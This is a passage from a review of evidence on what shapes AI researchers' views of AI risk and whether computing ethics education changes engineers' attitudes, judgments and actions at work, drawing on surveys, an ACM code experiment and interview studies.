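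Field tested the effect of learning more directly in an experiment. Respondents read one of four short, randomly chosen texts, then rated the nine statements again. Three texts, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. About 87 people completed this stage, or roughly 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference between the texts. The reading also took only five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a course.

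*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports surveys of the audience at an event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 57%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

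This supports the view that learning raises concern, at least briefly and among newcomers. But the survey had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another result from the survey points the other way. Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the arguments gave estimates no higher than people who had read little. If learning had a lasting effect, one would expect the well-read to start higher. The makeup of the audience may hide such an effect, because people who have read nothing about extinction are unlikely to attend a talk on it unless they are already worried.

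Self-selection is easy to see in safety courses and reading groups, which mostly attract students who are already interested. The influence of social circles is harder to separate from the other two explanations. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample had taken part in a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. A fellowship selects people who are already interested, teaches them the concepts and introduces them to one another, so all three explanations could apply to the same person.

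In a February 2026 survey, 59 leading figures in existential safety attending a summit on the subject gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, five times the median among AI researchers in 2023. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, one reader pointed out that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment", and the person who replied accepted this as fair. Some respondents had also read the summit's recommended memos before taking the survey, but the organisers thought the memos had less influence than the reader feared.

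Publication records confirm that separate circles exist. Roytburg and Miller, who found that 83% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics, as noted earlier, also measured the distance between the two groups by counting the co-authorship links between people. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. They also describe contact between the fields as fragile, because 88% of the shortest routes between them run through the best-connected 5% of authors. That share is only slightly higher than the 86% found with shuffled labels, and most co-authorship networks probably depend on a few busy people.

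A doctoral student who joins a safety or ethics group will therefore mostly work with people who share that group's framing. But students choose their groups and co-authors choose one another, so the separation between safety and ethics researchers could be a result of their framings as much as a cause.

On balance, self-selection and social circles explain Field's correlation at least as well as learning does. Vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Since 51% of respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, at least 14% must have held much the same idea without knowing the term. A sceptic could also turn the argument from ignorance against the most concerned respondents, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems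 work. That conclusion would be hasty from a survey this small, as would the opposite one.

A university with an oversubscribed safety course could run a better test by choosing at random from the qualified applicants and surveying all of them a year later, including those who didn't get a place. The applicants' prior interest could then no longer explain a difference between the two groups.

### How teaching compares with other influences

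None of the large surveys of researchers seems to have recorded whether respondents had studied ethics or safety. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about degrees and found that 71% had a doctorate. Field asked about occupation and experience. Kestin and Soares asked how much people had heard about the arguments, but not where they had heard them.

*Ethics by Configuration* cites a survey of 100 AI practitioners by Aastha Pant and colleagues. Most respondents were familiar with AI ethics, which they put down mainly to rules and policies at work. They considered formal education or training only somewhat helpful. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, most ratings of employers' ethics training were in the middle of the scale or just above it, but more people gave the lowest mark than the highest. These answers suggest that the workplace has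 more influence than a degree, at least on what developers recognise as an ethical issue. However, people are not very good at remembering where they learned something, and a half-forgotten lecture may help a new employee grasp a privacy policy faster.

The type of employer seems to make only a small difference to researchers' views on AI risk. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to worry about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and less likely to worry about the environment. They were also more likely to think the public worries too much. The sectors hardly differed on whether regulators should consider AI's effects on different groups. Some of the gaps may exist because people choose employers whose outlook suits them.

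Differences are larger between people with different beliefs about where the technology is heading. About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, though the survey didn't define the term. Of those respondents, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 10% of those who disagreed. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AI off, and people who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Some respondents may have assessed the risk before deciding what to build, while others may have played down the risk of something they already wanted.

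Expectations about how many actors will be able to develop frontier AI also affect worries about power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, 46% expected only a few to be able to do so in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. The first group will naturally worry more about concentrated power, and the second about preventing misuse by so many developers. An ethics course can teach someone to ask who controls a technology, but answering that question for frontier AI requires a forecast of the cost of computing.

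There is little evidence on how views of AI risk vary by country. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people in 92 countries and found that respondents in Britain did not differ much from the rest on the major issues, but they offered the survey only in English. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it in about 74. This difference might well lead to different worries, but it doesn't show what those worries were.

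Of the influences on practitioners' views of AI risk, recent progress in AI is the one that teaching explains least, because a practitioner's degree does not change after she graduates. Rapid progress changed when researchers expected powerful AI much more than how dangerous they thought it would be. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, researchers' median date for AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, while their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at about 5%.

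In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her even as she updated her predictions. Another, Laura Weidinger, mentioned governance and the public interest as well as safety, so people who frame the issue differently evidently signed the same text. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes the wider alarm that autumn to a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers.

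In September 2026, Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). New learning does not easily explain this warning, because he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and so had known the main concepts for at least ten years. Knowing the concepts may have determined which danger he looked for, while events may have determined how close he thought it was. If teaching has a similar effect on other practitioners, a survey soon after graduation could miss it entirely.

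*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some researchers have probably changed their minds since 2024, when 3% put existential risk first. But a researcher might want to slow development because of jobs, fraud or the power of a few companies, so only a repeat of the 2024 question would show how many had come to fear losing control.

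## Do ethics courses change attitudes and judgment?

Surveys of AI researchers rarely record what respondents studied, so the evidence on ethics courses comes mainly from students and from a few surveys in which working engineers look back on their education. Most of this evidence is self-reported, and many publications on the subject do not measure learning.

### How researchers have studied the question

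Hillis and colleagues reviewed 43 publications on AI ethics teaching and listed which ones evaluated it with a survey, an assignment or exam, or student interviews. Counting each publication once, 19 did and 24 had no listed evaluation. Those 24 are less of a concern than they might seem, because many of the 43 were essays or course proposals. The reviewers also listed what each publication said students gained. Twenty-eight reported greater ethical awareness, but 12 of those had no listed evaluation. Twenty reported better ethical reasoning, but only two of those had used an assignment or exam, which would at least have allowed someone to assess students' arguments.

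The wider literature on computing ethics has the same weakness. Brown and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and found, according to Hillis and colleagues, that teachers often relied on students' self-reports, course evaluations or their own reflections instead of testing what students had learned. Padiyath and colleagues add that few studies used a validated questionnaire. When each team writes its own questions, readers cannot compare the size of a four-point rise at Toronto with that of a rise at Northeastern.

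Hillis and colleagues found no study that followed students over time, and few that reported neutral or negative results. Teachers whose students did not change may not have written a paper about it. The reviewers also found no direct comparison of standalone and embedded teaching in AI ethics. The closest they found was a 2020 study of business ethics courses by Coldwell and colleagues, which also relied on self-reports. Its postgraduate students rated the two formats about equally effective, although their comments suggested that standalone courses were better for theory and embedded ones for practical decisions.

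### Engineering students' declining concern for public welfare

One older study did follow students for years, and its result was discouraging. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech tracked 326 students who entered engineering programmes at four American colleges in 2003, just over half of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The students answered a survey every spring and again 18 months after graduation. They rated how important three things were to a successful career: their ethical and professional responsibilities, a grasp of what technology leads to, and knowledge of how people use machines. They also rated how much they personally cared about improving society, helping others, promoting racial understanding and being active in their community.

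Engineering students left college less concerned about public welfare than when they entered, according to Rice University's *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013). Those who went into engineering jobs did not regain that concern.

Cech attributes the decline to a "culture of disengagement" that rests on three beliefs: that social and political questions are irrelevant to real engineering, that social skills are separate from technical skills and worth less, and that people succeed through talent and effort. The third belief makes it easy to see inequality as nobody's fault. These students would have learned their profession's code of ethics, so if Cech is right, the rest of the degree influenced them more than the code did.

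The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. The sample included only people who had entered engineering, so it can't show whether students of history or biology also became less idealistic between 18 and 22. Students who graduated on time in 2007 would have answered the final survey around the end of 2008, during a financial crisis, when new engineers might have cared more about keeping a job than about improving society. The students also entered university long before AI ethics courses were common, and many were not studying computing.

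Cech's evidence about causes comes from asking students what their programmes emphasised. Those who thought their programme stressed ethical and social issues later scored higher on all four of her measures. She finds this hopeful because programmes can change what they emphasise. However, students' beliefs varied little between the four colleges, even though the colleges differed in emphasis. Students who already care about ethics may also notice it more in lectures, which would link perceived emphasis to concern even if the teaching had no effect.

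In the same data, students who differed by one point in an early survey on the importance of professional and ethical responsibilities differed by only about 0.28 points a few years later, after allowing for college and background. Some of that narrowing is ordinary noise from relying on a single survey question, but a student's answer at the end of an ethics course may still be a poor predictor of her answer a few years into a job.

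### Later surveys of engineers and students

In *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, Frye and Streiner (2026) put three of Cech's questions to 1,675 first-year engineering students at seven universities in the United States, the Netherlands and China. Students who had encountered ethics content in courses on other subjects gave higher ratings on all three questions. Their odds of giving a higher rating to professional and ethical responsibilities were 1.76 times those of other students. Students who had taken a dedicated ethics course for technical professions differed clearly from other students on only one question, and those who had taken a general ethics or philosophy course did not differ clearly on any.

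This looks like support for embedding ethics in technical courses, but it comes from a single survey, and the students' country mattered more than their ethics teaching. On the same question, the odds ratio for country was 2.34, and American students gave the highest ratings. If American students had also encountered more ethics in their other classes, part of the apparent benefit could be a national difference. The students were in their first year, so some had probably encountered the ethics content at school. The study also can't show whether their concern will decline as it did among Cech's students.

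*Left on their Own* reports on interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university. Most were deeply concerned about the dangers of AI, but most also felt unprepared to deal with them at work. In The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, two of the researchers quote a student who asked in return, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" About a third of the students were apathetic about ethics training. For the others, a course that tried only to make them care would have addressed the wrong problem.

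Working engineers who remember being taught about public welfare do report feeling better prepared. Cech, Finelli and colleagues (2022) gave 120 employed engineers one of four ethical dilemmas, chosen at random. Those who said they had received this training as undergraduates were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work, less uncomfortable about reporting it, and less likely to think colleagues would respect them less if they did. Choosing the dilemmas at random makes the answers fairer to compare, but the study can't show whether the training caused these differences, because the engineers weren't randomly assigned to it. Engineers who were already comfortable speaking up may have chosen the courses, or remembered them better.

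### An experiment with the ACM's code

Judgment is easier to test experimentally than changes in attitude over a degree, because researchers can give everyone the same case and vary one thing. The ACM intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code changes what people decide.

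The researchers first tried interviewing people about their own ethical decisions, but some could not remember any and others seemed uncomfortable discussing them. So they collected 82 posts about ethics from an online forum for software engineers and sorted them into six themes, such as the duty to report a problem, the collection of user data and honesty to customers. They turned these into short scenarios, added some from an earlier study of business students, and kept 11. Where possible, they chose scenarios that a trial group had disagreed about, since a code of ethics can hardly help with a decision that everyone finds obvious.

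The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who received extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. One group, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other group read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then went through the scenarios in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

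The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The researchers could track whether students had looked at the code, and the result stayed the same when they excluded two who apparently had not. The percentages below come from the published counts for four of the scenarios.

| Answer | Students, code | Students, no code | Professionals, code | Professionals, no code |
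|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would write software that evades a test | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Would stay late instead of copying data to take home | 93% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| More popular answer on a duty to report | 79% | 68% | 71% | 59% |
| More popular answer on an intellectual property question | 45% | 47% | 71% | 50% |

The scenario about evading a test resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Forty per cent of the professionals said they would write such software, and those who had just read the code of ethics were no less willing than the rest. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

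The experiment rules out a large effect more convincingly than a small one. With about 50 professionals in each group, a gap in a single scenario had to be nearly 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and even larger after the researchers corrected for running 11 tests. The 21-point gap among professionals on intellectual property was not significant after that correction, and students showed no similar gap. On the duty to report, students and professionals both shifted by about 12 points in the same direction, which could be a small real effect or chance. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed reminder with a vague one.

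The study replicated work by Cleek and Leonard, who found in 1998 that company codes had no significant effect on business students. McNamara and colleagues got the same result with a different code and profession. But they also cite six studies, mostly of managers and business students, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code. An employer's code may influence people more than one from a professional society, especially as only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of the ACM before the study.

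The result suggests that just reading the code of ethics aloud in class would do little, but it is much weaker evidence about a full course. Participants were given scenarios in which the ethical problem was already stated, whereas a good course tries to teach students to notice problems that nobody has pointed out. The scenarios also offered only two actions, so a developer who had learned to look for a third, such as asking for an independent review, could only tick "unsure". Participants stated what they would do rather than making real decisions. Lena, the invented practitioner, already knows that her decision is an ethical one because the testers have told her about the danger. She needs to work out how much risk is too much, which she could not learn by rereading the code.

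McNamara and colleagues also found a hint that knowing about a real scandal might work better. After the scenarios, 19 of the students mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story, and none of them had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (27%). The researchers suggest that developers might make better decisions if they connected their choices with well-known scandals, which would support teachers who start from cases like the Therac-25. But students who follow the news may differ from those who don't, and anyone who recognises a scandal also knows which answer looks bad. Only one professional mentioned the story, even though most were over 40 and it had been in the news for years. Many of them probably skipped the question, so the answers are a poor measure of who had heard of the scandal.

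### What people who took an ethics course believe

Padiyath and colleagues come closer to testing whole courses. They developed a questionnaire about computing ethics and gave it to two samples, of 474 and 464 people, through the online survey platform Prolific. All lived in the United States and had some education in computer science, and more than half were undergraduates. The researchers used the first sample to group questions that each person tended to answer alike, and the second to check the grouping. 62% of respondents said they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism.

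| What the questions measured | Coefficient for having taken a course | Approximate gap on the six-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Personal effectiveness (feeling able to recognise and raise ethical issues) | .30 | 0.7 |
| System responsiveness (believing that workplaces listen to such concerns) | .27 | 0.6 |
| Techno-solutionism | .17 | 0.4 |
| Valuing ethics in the training of software engineers | .11 | 0.2 |
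| Valuing the perspectives of marginalised groups | .08 (could be chance) | 0.2 |

The coefficients compare people who had taken a course with people who had not, after allowing for age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were still students. A coefficient of .30 does not mean that a course makes people 30% more effective. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, and it applies to both sides of the comparison. To turn the coefficient into points on the questionnaire, one multiplies it by the standard deviation of the answers and divides by that of the course variable. For a yes-or-no question with a share *p* of yeses, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is √(0.62 × 0.38), or about 0.49. Answers on personal effectiveness had a standard deviation of 1.08, so the gap is

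0.30 × 1.08 / 0.49 ≈ 0.7 points.

This is a fairly large gap for a survey of attitudes. (The analysis lists 472 people, which is more than the second sample contained, so there is a slip somewhere in the paper, though it is unlikely to matter much.)

Some of the gap in personal effectiveness may exist almost by definition. One statement in that group is that the respondent is better informed about the ethics of technology than most software developers they work with. Someone who has taken a course on the subject has good reason to agree, even if they would handle a real problem no better than their colleagues. The evaluations of ethics modules at Toronto also had difficulty distinguishing confidence from skill.

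The belief that workplaces respond to concerns is useful only if it is true. Lena's final-year course was standalone, so she would count among the course-takers. If she resembled the average course-taker, she would expect her company to listen when she raised the danger of the new model. That expectation might encourage her to speak, but it would leave her badly prepared for what to do next if her manager overruled her.

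### Do courses encourage techno-solutionism?

The link with techno-solutionism is the most awkward finding for teachers, because most ethics courses presumably try to discourage the belief that technology alone can solve social problems. The finding also depends on how the answers were scored. The questionnaire marks statements such as "Computing technologies benefit everyone equally" as reverse-coded. Researchers normally flip the answers to such statements before the analysis, so that strong agreement (6) becomes 1 and a high score means less techno-solutionism. If Padiyath and colleagues had done that here, the coefficient of .17 would mean that course-takers were *less* inclined to techno-solutionism.

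The researchers do not say outright how they scored these statements, but they interpret a high score as more techno-solutionism, and most of the evidence supports this. The reverse-coding marks no longer appear in their list of statements for the second sample. Women and non-binary respondents scored lower than men on this measure but higher on valuing ethics training and marginalised perspectives, which would be odd if a low score meant more faith in technology. One result from the first sample suggests the opposite interpretation. A statement that computing should inform human decisions and not replace them was positively associated with a near-opposite statement, as one would expect if the researchers had already reversed the answers to the latter. They most likely reversed the answers in the first sample but not in the second, which would make their interpretation right.

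Padiyath and colleagues worry that courses may teach students to see ethical problems as technical puzzles. This is plausible for courses that treat bias mainly as a measurement problem. A student who has learned methods for correcting biased datasets might well agree with the survey statement "Biases in datasets can always be corrected with the right techniques". But the survey did not ask what the courses contained, so its results don't distinguish a course on fairness metrics from one on utilitarianism.

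The researchers also suggest that optimism may play a part. Faith in technology correlated with the belief that workplaces respond to concerns (.44), and optimistic people might agree with both. A habit of agreeing with survey statements could have a similar effect. That habit probably isn't the full explanation, because faith in technology had no correlation with valuing marginalised perspectives, even though those statements also invited agreement.

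### From courses to attitudes to action

Padiyath and colleagues also asked respondents what they had done about ethical problems at work, such as discussing them with colleagues or managers, refusing to work on a project, or telling people outside the company. Among the 132 people analyzed who had noticed a problem, those who had acted scored higher on personal effectiveness (coefficient .16) and on the belief that workplaces respond (.21). The researchers call these relationships strong, but .16 is close to the smallest coefficient distinguishable from chance in a sample of this size.

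The study therefore connects courses with attitudes, and attitudes with reported action. It does not report whether people who had taken a course were more likely to act. It is tempting to fill the gap by multiplying the two links:

- through personal effectiveness, .30 × .16 ≈ .05
- through the belief that workplaces respond, .27 × .21 ≈ .06

If the first product were a real effect, and about half of the people who noticed a problem acted on it, a coefficient of .05 would mean that a course led about five more people in every hundred to act. Adding the two products would exaggerate the effect because the two attitudes are strongly correlated (.62).

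The product doesn't estimate the effect of taking a course, though. People who choose an ethics course may already have been more confident, which would explain part of the .30. In the second link, action may influence attitude rather than the reverse, and the researchers' calculation treats action as the predictor and attitude as the outcome. The links also come from different groups of people. The first covers nearly everyone, while the second covers only those who had worked in industry and noticed a problem. If courses help people notice problems, they change who is in the second group. A course might also influence action without changing either attitude, for instance by teaching an engineer whom to contact.

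Even as plain statistics, two weak links say almost nothing about the connection between their ends. If course-taking has a correlation of *a* with an attitude, and the attitude has a correlation of *b* with action, then the correlation between course-taking and action can lie anywhere between

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If .30 and .16 are simple correlations, that range runs from −.89 to .99. The published figures are therefore compatible with courses making people either much more or much less likely to act.

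Directly comparing people who had taken a course with those who had not would have been better, but 132 people are too few. If 62% of them had taken a course, the two groups would have had to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. To detect a five-point difference reliably, a survey would need around 3,000 people who had noticed an ethical problem at work.

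Cech and Cynthia Finelli compare training with action directly in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, a survey of a representative sample of practising engineers in the United States. Engineers who said their engineering classes had trained them in their responsibilities to the public were more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have taken action over one. According to The Conversation, the survey covered more than 500 engineers, and those with formal training were 30% more likely to have noticed an issue and 52% more likely to have acted. These figures are relative, so if, for example, 20 in every 100 untrained engineers had acted, about 30 in every 100 trained ones would have.

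If the figure for action covers all the engineers, much of the gap could be because trained engineers noticed more problems. Dividing 1.52 by 1.30 gives about 1.17, so among engineers who had noticed an issue, the trained ones would have been only about 17% more likely to act. That would suggest that courses improve engineers' ability to recognize problems more than their willingness to act on them. Recognition would still matter, since engineers can't act on problems they haven't noticed.

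Training from employers or professional societies had comparatively little impact in this survey. In Aastha Pant's survey of AI practitioners, workplace rules mattered more than formal education, which suggests almost the opposite. But the two surveys asked about different things, and an employee can know a company's AI policy well without ever having challenged a decision.

The engineers in Cech and Finelli's survey reported both their training and their actions from memory. An engineer who once confronted a manager over a safety problem has good reason to remember a lecture on whistleblowing, while a colleague who attended the same lecture but never needed it may report having had no training. Universities could avoid this problem by using their own records. When a department makes an ethics course compulsory, researchers could survey the last students who did not have to take it and the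 first who did, after similar lengths of time at work. Researchers would not have to rely on anyone's memory of the course, and the students would not have chosen their group.

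## What engineers do with ethical concerns when choosing jobs and at work

Abdalla and colleagues first asked 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States where they had applied for jobs, and then asked what troubled them ethically. Job applications are harder to misremember than conversations with a manager, and students apply while their ethics teaching is still fairly recent.

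### Choosing an employer

Respondents ranked six considerations in a job search, plus an optional seventh of their own. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31. Professional development, work-life balance and location averaged between 3.2 and 3.5, workplace culture averaged 4.09, and ethical concerns came last of the six at 5.01. Of the 129 respondents, 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, as had 70% of the 90 who were in their final year or had recently graduated.

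People who rank ethics low when choosing a job may still care about it. Someone who would never work for an arms manufacturer might rule out such companies first and then choose among the rest by salary. The survey gives some idea of how many people do this, because the strongest answer on each of its five issues was that the respondent would not apply to any company involved. Between 9% and 23% of the final-year students and graduates chose that answer, depending on the issue, so on each issue most did not rule out the companies involved.

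The survey then compared each person's concerns with the companies they had applied to. If someone worried about, say, privacy had applied to a company known for invading it, the survey showed them examples and asked whether this changed their mind. Only 55% said they were now less likely to apply.

Some of these people had not contradicted themselves, even though the overall pattern looks like widespread hypocrisy. The two weaker levels of concern allowed for applying to other teams at the same company, so a student who chose one of them and applied to Amazon may have done what she said she would. Fourteen final-year students and graduates answered the follow-up question on the environment, although only seven in the whole group had said they would avoid every company that harms it. In 27 of the 72 published answers about awareness, the respondent had not known about the company's conduct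 at all.

Of those who would not change their minds, about a fifth said that prestige and salary mattered more, and about as many wanted to know more about the particular role. Others thought such companies were impossible to avoid. Students also argued that someone else would take the job if they didn't, or that managers and lawmakers were responsible. Canadians more often wrote about needing any job at all, and one would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Americans more often wrote about the money.

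The job market probably made a difference. In May 2022, Widder (2022), in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, told programmers that they could leave an employer over an ethical concern with little or no gap in employment or loss of pay. A few years later, one of Abdalla and colleagues' respondents wrote that job listings had fallen by 35%. If a lecturer advised students in 2022 to leave employers over ethical concerns, that advice soon became much harder to follow. Abdalla and colleagues suggest making it easier, for example by supporting graduates who take public-interest jobs, much as American law graduates can have loans forgiven for public service.

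### A sample with no untaught group

Almost all of these students had received some ethics teaching. Abdalla and colleagues checked the degree requirements of every institution with more than one respondent, which together accounted for about 83% of the sample. They found that 56% required a standalone ethics course, and all but one of the others taught ethics through compulsory modules.

Measuring the teaching's effect requires knowing how similar students behave without it. Perhaps 85% of them would have applied to the big companies, which would mean the teaching had a large effect, or perhaps 70% would have applied anyway. The survey results are consistent with both. Compulsory teaching reduces self-selection, but here it also left no untaught students for comparison. Comparing students who had a whole course with those who had modules would show at most which format works better, and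 the study doesn't report that comparison.

The 39 respondents who were not yet in their final year are the closest thing to a less-taught group. They ranked ethical concerns slightly higher than the older group (4.82 against 5.09), and fewer had applied to a big company (54% against 70%). These differences are in the same direction as the decline in concern that Cech found among engineering students. But younger students have had less reason to apply for jobs, and the gap in rank is small enough to be due to chance.

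Differences between universities show how easily other influences could hide an effect of ethics teaching. At the University of Toronto, which has taught ethics modules since 2020, 15 of the 19 older respondents had applied to a big company, compared with 6 of 15 at Queen's University in Ontario. Abdalla and colleagues point out that the big companies recruit actively at Toronto and that its culture is more competitive, so the gap is not good evidence that the modules led students to apply.

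Abdalla and colleagues suggest that the curriculum may help explain why nearly half of the respondents had no concern about military uses of their work. They note that none of the syllabuses in Fiesler, Garrett and Beard's 2020 study covered military applications, while just over half covered privacy. This explanation works less well for concern about the environment. The AI ethics courses that Garrett and colleagues examined also left out the environment, yet only 21% of the older students were unconcerned about it, about the same as for privacy (22%), so students evidently pick up some of their concerns elsewhere.

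Several syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents used industry scandals as cases, but only one treated students as future workers with responsibilities of their own. If that is typical, most of these students had never had a class on the decision the survey covered.

### What working engineers did

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did next. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Engineers who had never noticed an ethical problem had little reason to reply. Some respondents also came from the blog that carried Widder's article about leaving, which ended with an invitation to take a survey. The study can therefore show what engineers try and what gets in the way,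 but not how often they act on their concerns.

Military uses were the most common concern (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Engineers found it harder to resolve concerns that called more of the company's business into question.

| Concern about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry mistake |
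| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that would deny some people insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A whole product | Telecoms software that seemed to help the government spy on people | The engineer did as little work as possible and found another job |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

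The first two cases involved the same man, with the same education and presumably the same conscience. But in one case, accidents had made everyone nervous about cranes, while in the other, the insurance client told him she didn't care.

Some engineers succeeded by presenting an ethical concern as a business one. A researcher who disliked a plan to identify people from photographs told managers that the team was too small for it, and persuaded them to build something that only checks whether two photographs show the same person. Others confronted their managers. An engineer working on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered. A few engineers did bad work on purpose, including one who had been told to get around spam filters.

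Engineers can ask for a different project, and an AI educator told IT Brew, in *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), that many organisations will agree. Widder and colleagues' respondents, however, found that this required seniority and an employer with other projects to offer. Resigning had mixed results. One company hired a replacement, but another engineer heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. The argument that someone else will do the work, which Abdalla and colleagues' students also used, is weaker when replacements are harder to find.

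People said that savings, dependants and visas affected how hard it was to act. An engineer on an American H-1B visa who loses a job may have to leave the country unless he finds another quickly. Hostile managers discouraged objections, and so did friendly ones, because people did not want to disappoint them. One interviewee, who worked in the aid sector, quoted his organisation's own code of ethics to its senior managers, and a director told him that his career in the sector was "pretty much over".

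Education is not among the influences that Widder and colleagues describe. They conclude that teaching people to spot ethical problems is not enough, since their respondents had spotted problems but lacked the power to fix them. They want courses to cover negotiation, career planning, whistleblowing and unions. This is sensible advice, but the sample makes spotting problems look easier than it is. An engineer who built the insurance feature without noticing anything wrong would not have answered the survey, though a course on recognising problems might have helped her.

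Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024, whether or not they had ethical concerns. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for instance by building a security feature that could be used to watch citizens, 74% said they would build it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter. The example is broad, because many ordinary security features could be used that way. Still, more than half of the developers at social media companies would comply without much objection, while those in business or educational software were more likely to resist. Miklian and Hoelscher do not report what the developers had studied.

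### Responsibility at a distance

Engineers can also recognise a harm and sincerely believe that someone else is responsible for preventing it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most AI products involve many organisations. A university might publish a method, an open-source project might turn it into a free model, a contractor might adapt the model, and a power station might use it to detect intruders.

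The interviewees tended to place responsibility further along this chain. A researcher with a general method for improving models could think of no worrying use for it beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. An engineer who had built a translation demo left the problem of bias to whichever client deployed it. A technical lead whose company sold virtual reality software to defence clients was closer to the users, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with them. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and sells one to a customer who uses it to make gun barrels. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who can remedy such harms, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

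Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity is good engineering, and computing degrees teach it as such. But a student who spends years learning to ignore whatever lies outside her module may come to ignore the people outside it too. If so, the technical part of a degree also shapes how engineers see their responsibilities, and students spend many more hours on it than on ethics.

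A company that develops a general-purpose model, like the one Lena's team advises, is near the start of the supply chain, where Widder and Nafus found people most inclined to call their work neutral. Testing a model for its use in biological weapons counteracts this by making one distant misuse part of somebody's job. But the work is still divided inside the company, so the testers can say they only measure, Lena's team can say it only advises, and the executives can say they followed the advice.

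Some interviewees found ways to act within their own part of the chain. One team removed tools that would have made it too easy to turn face-detection software into software that identifies people. A determined person could still do it, but with more effort. Another engineer watched a client's footage of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them for resting. She may have been the only person who had looked at the footage. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest.

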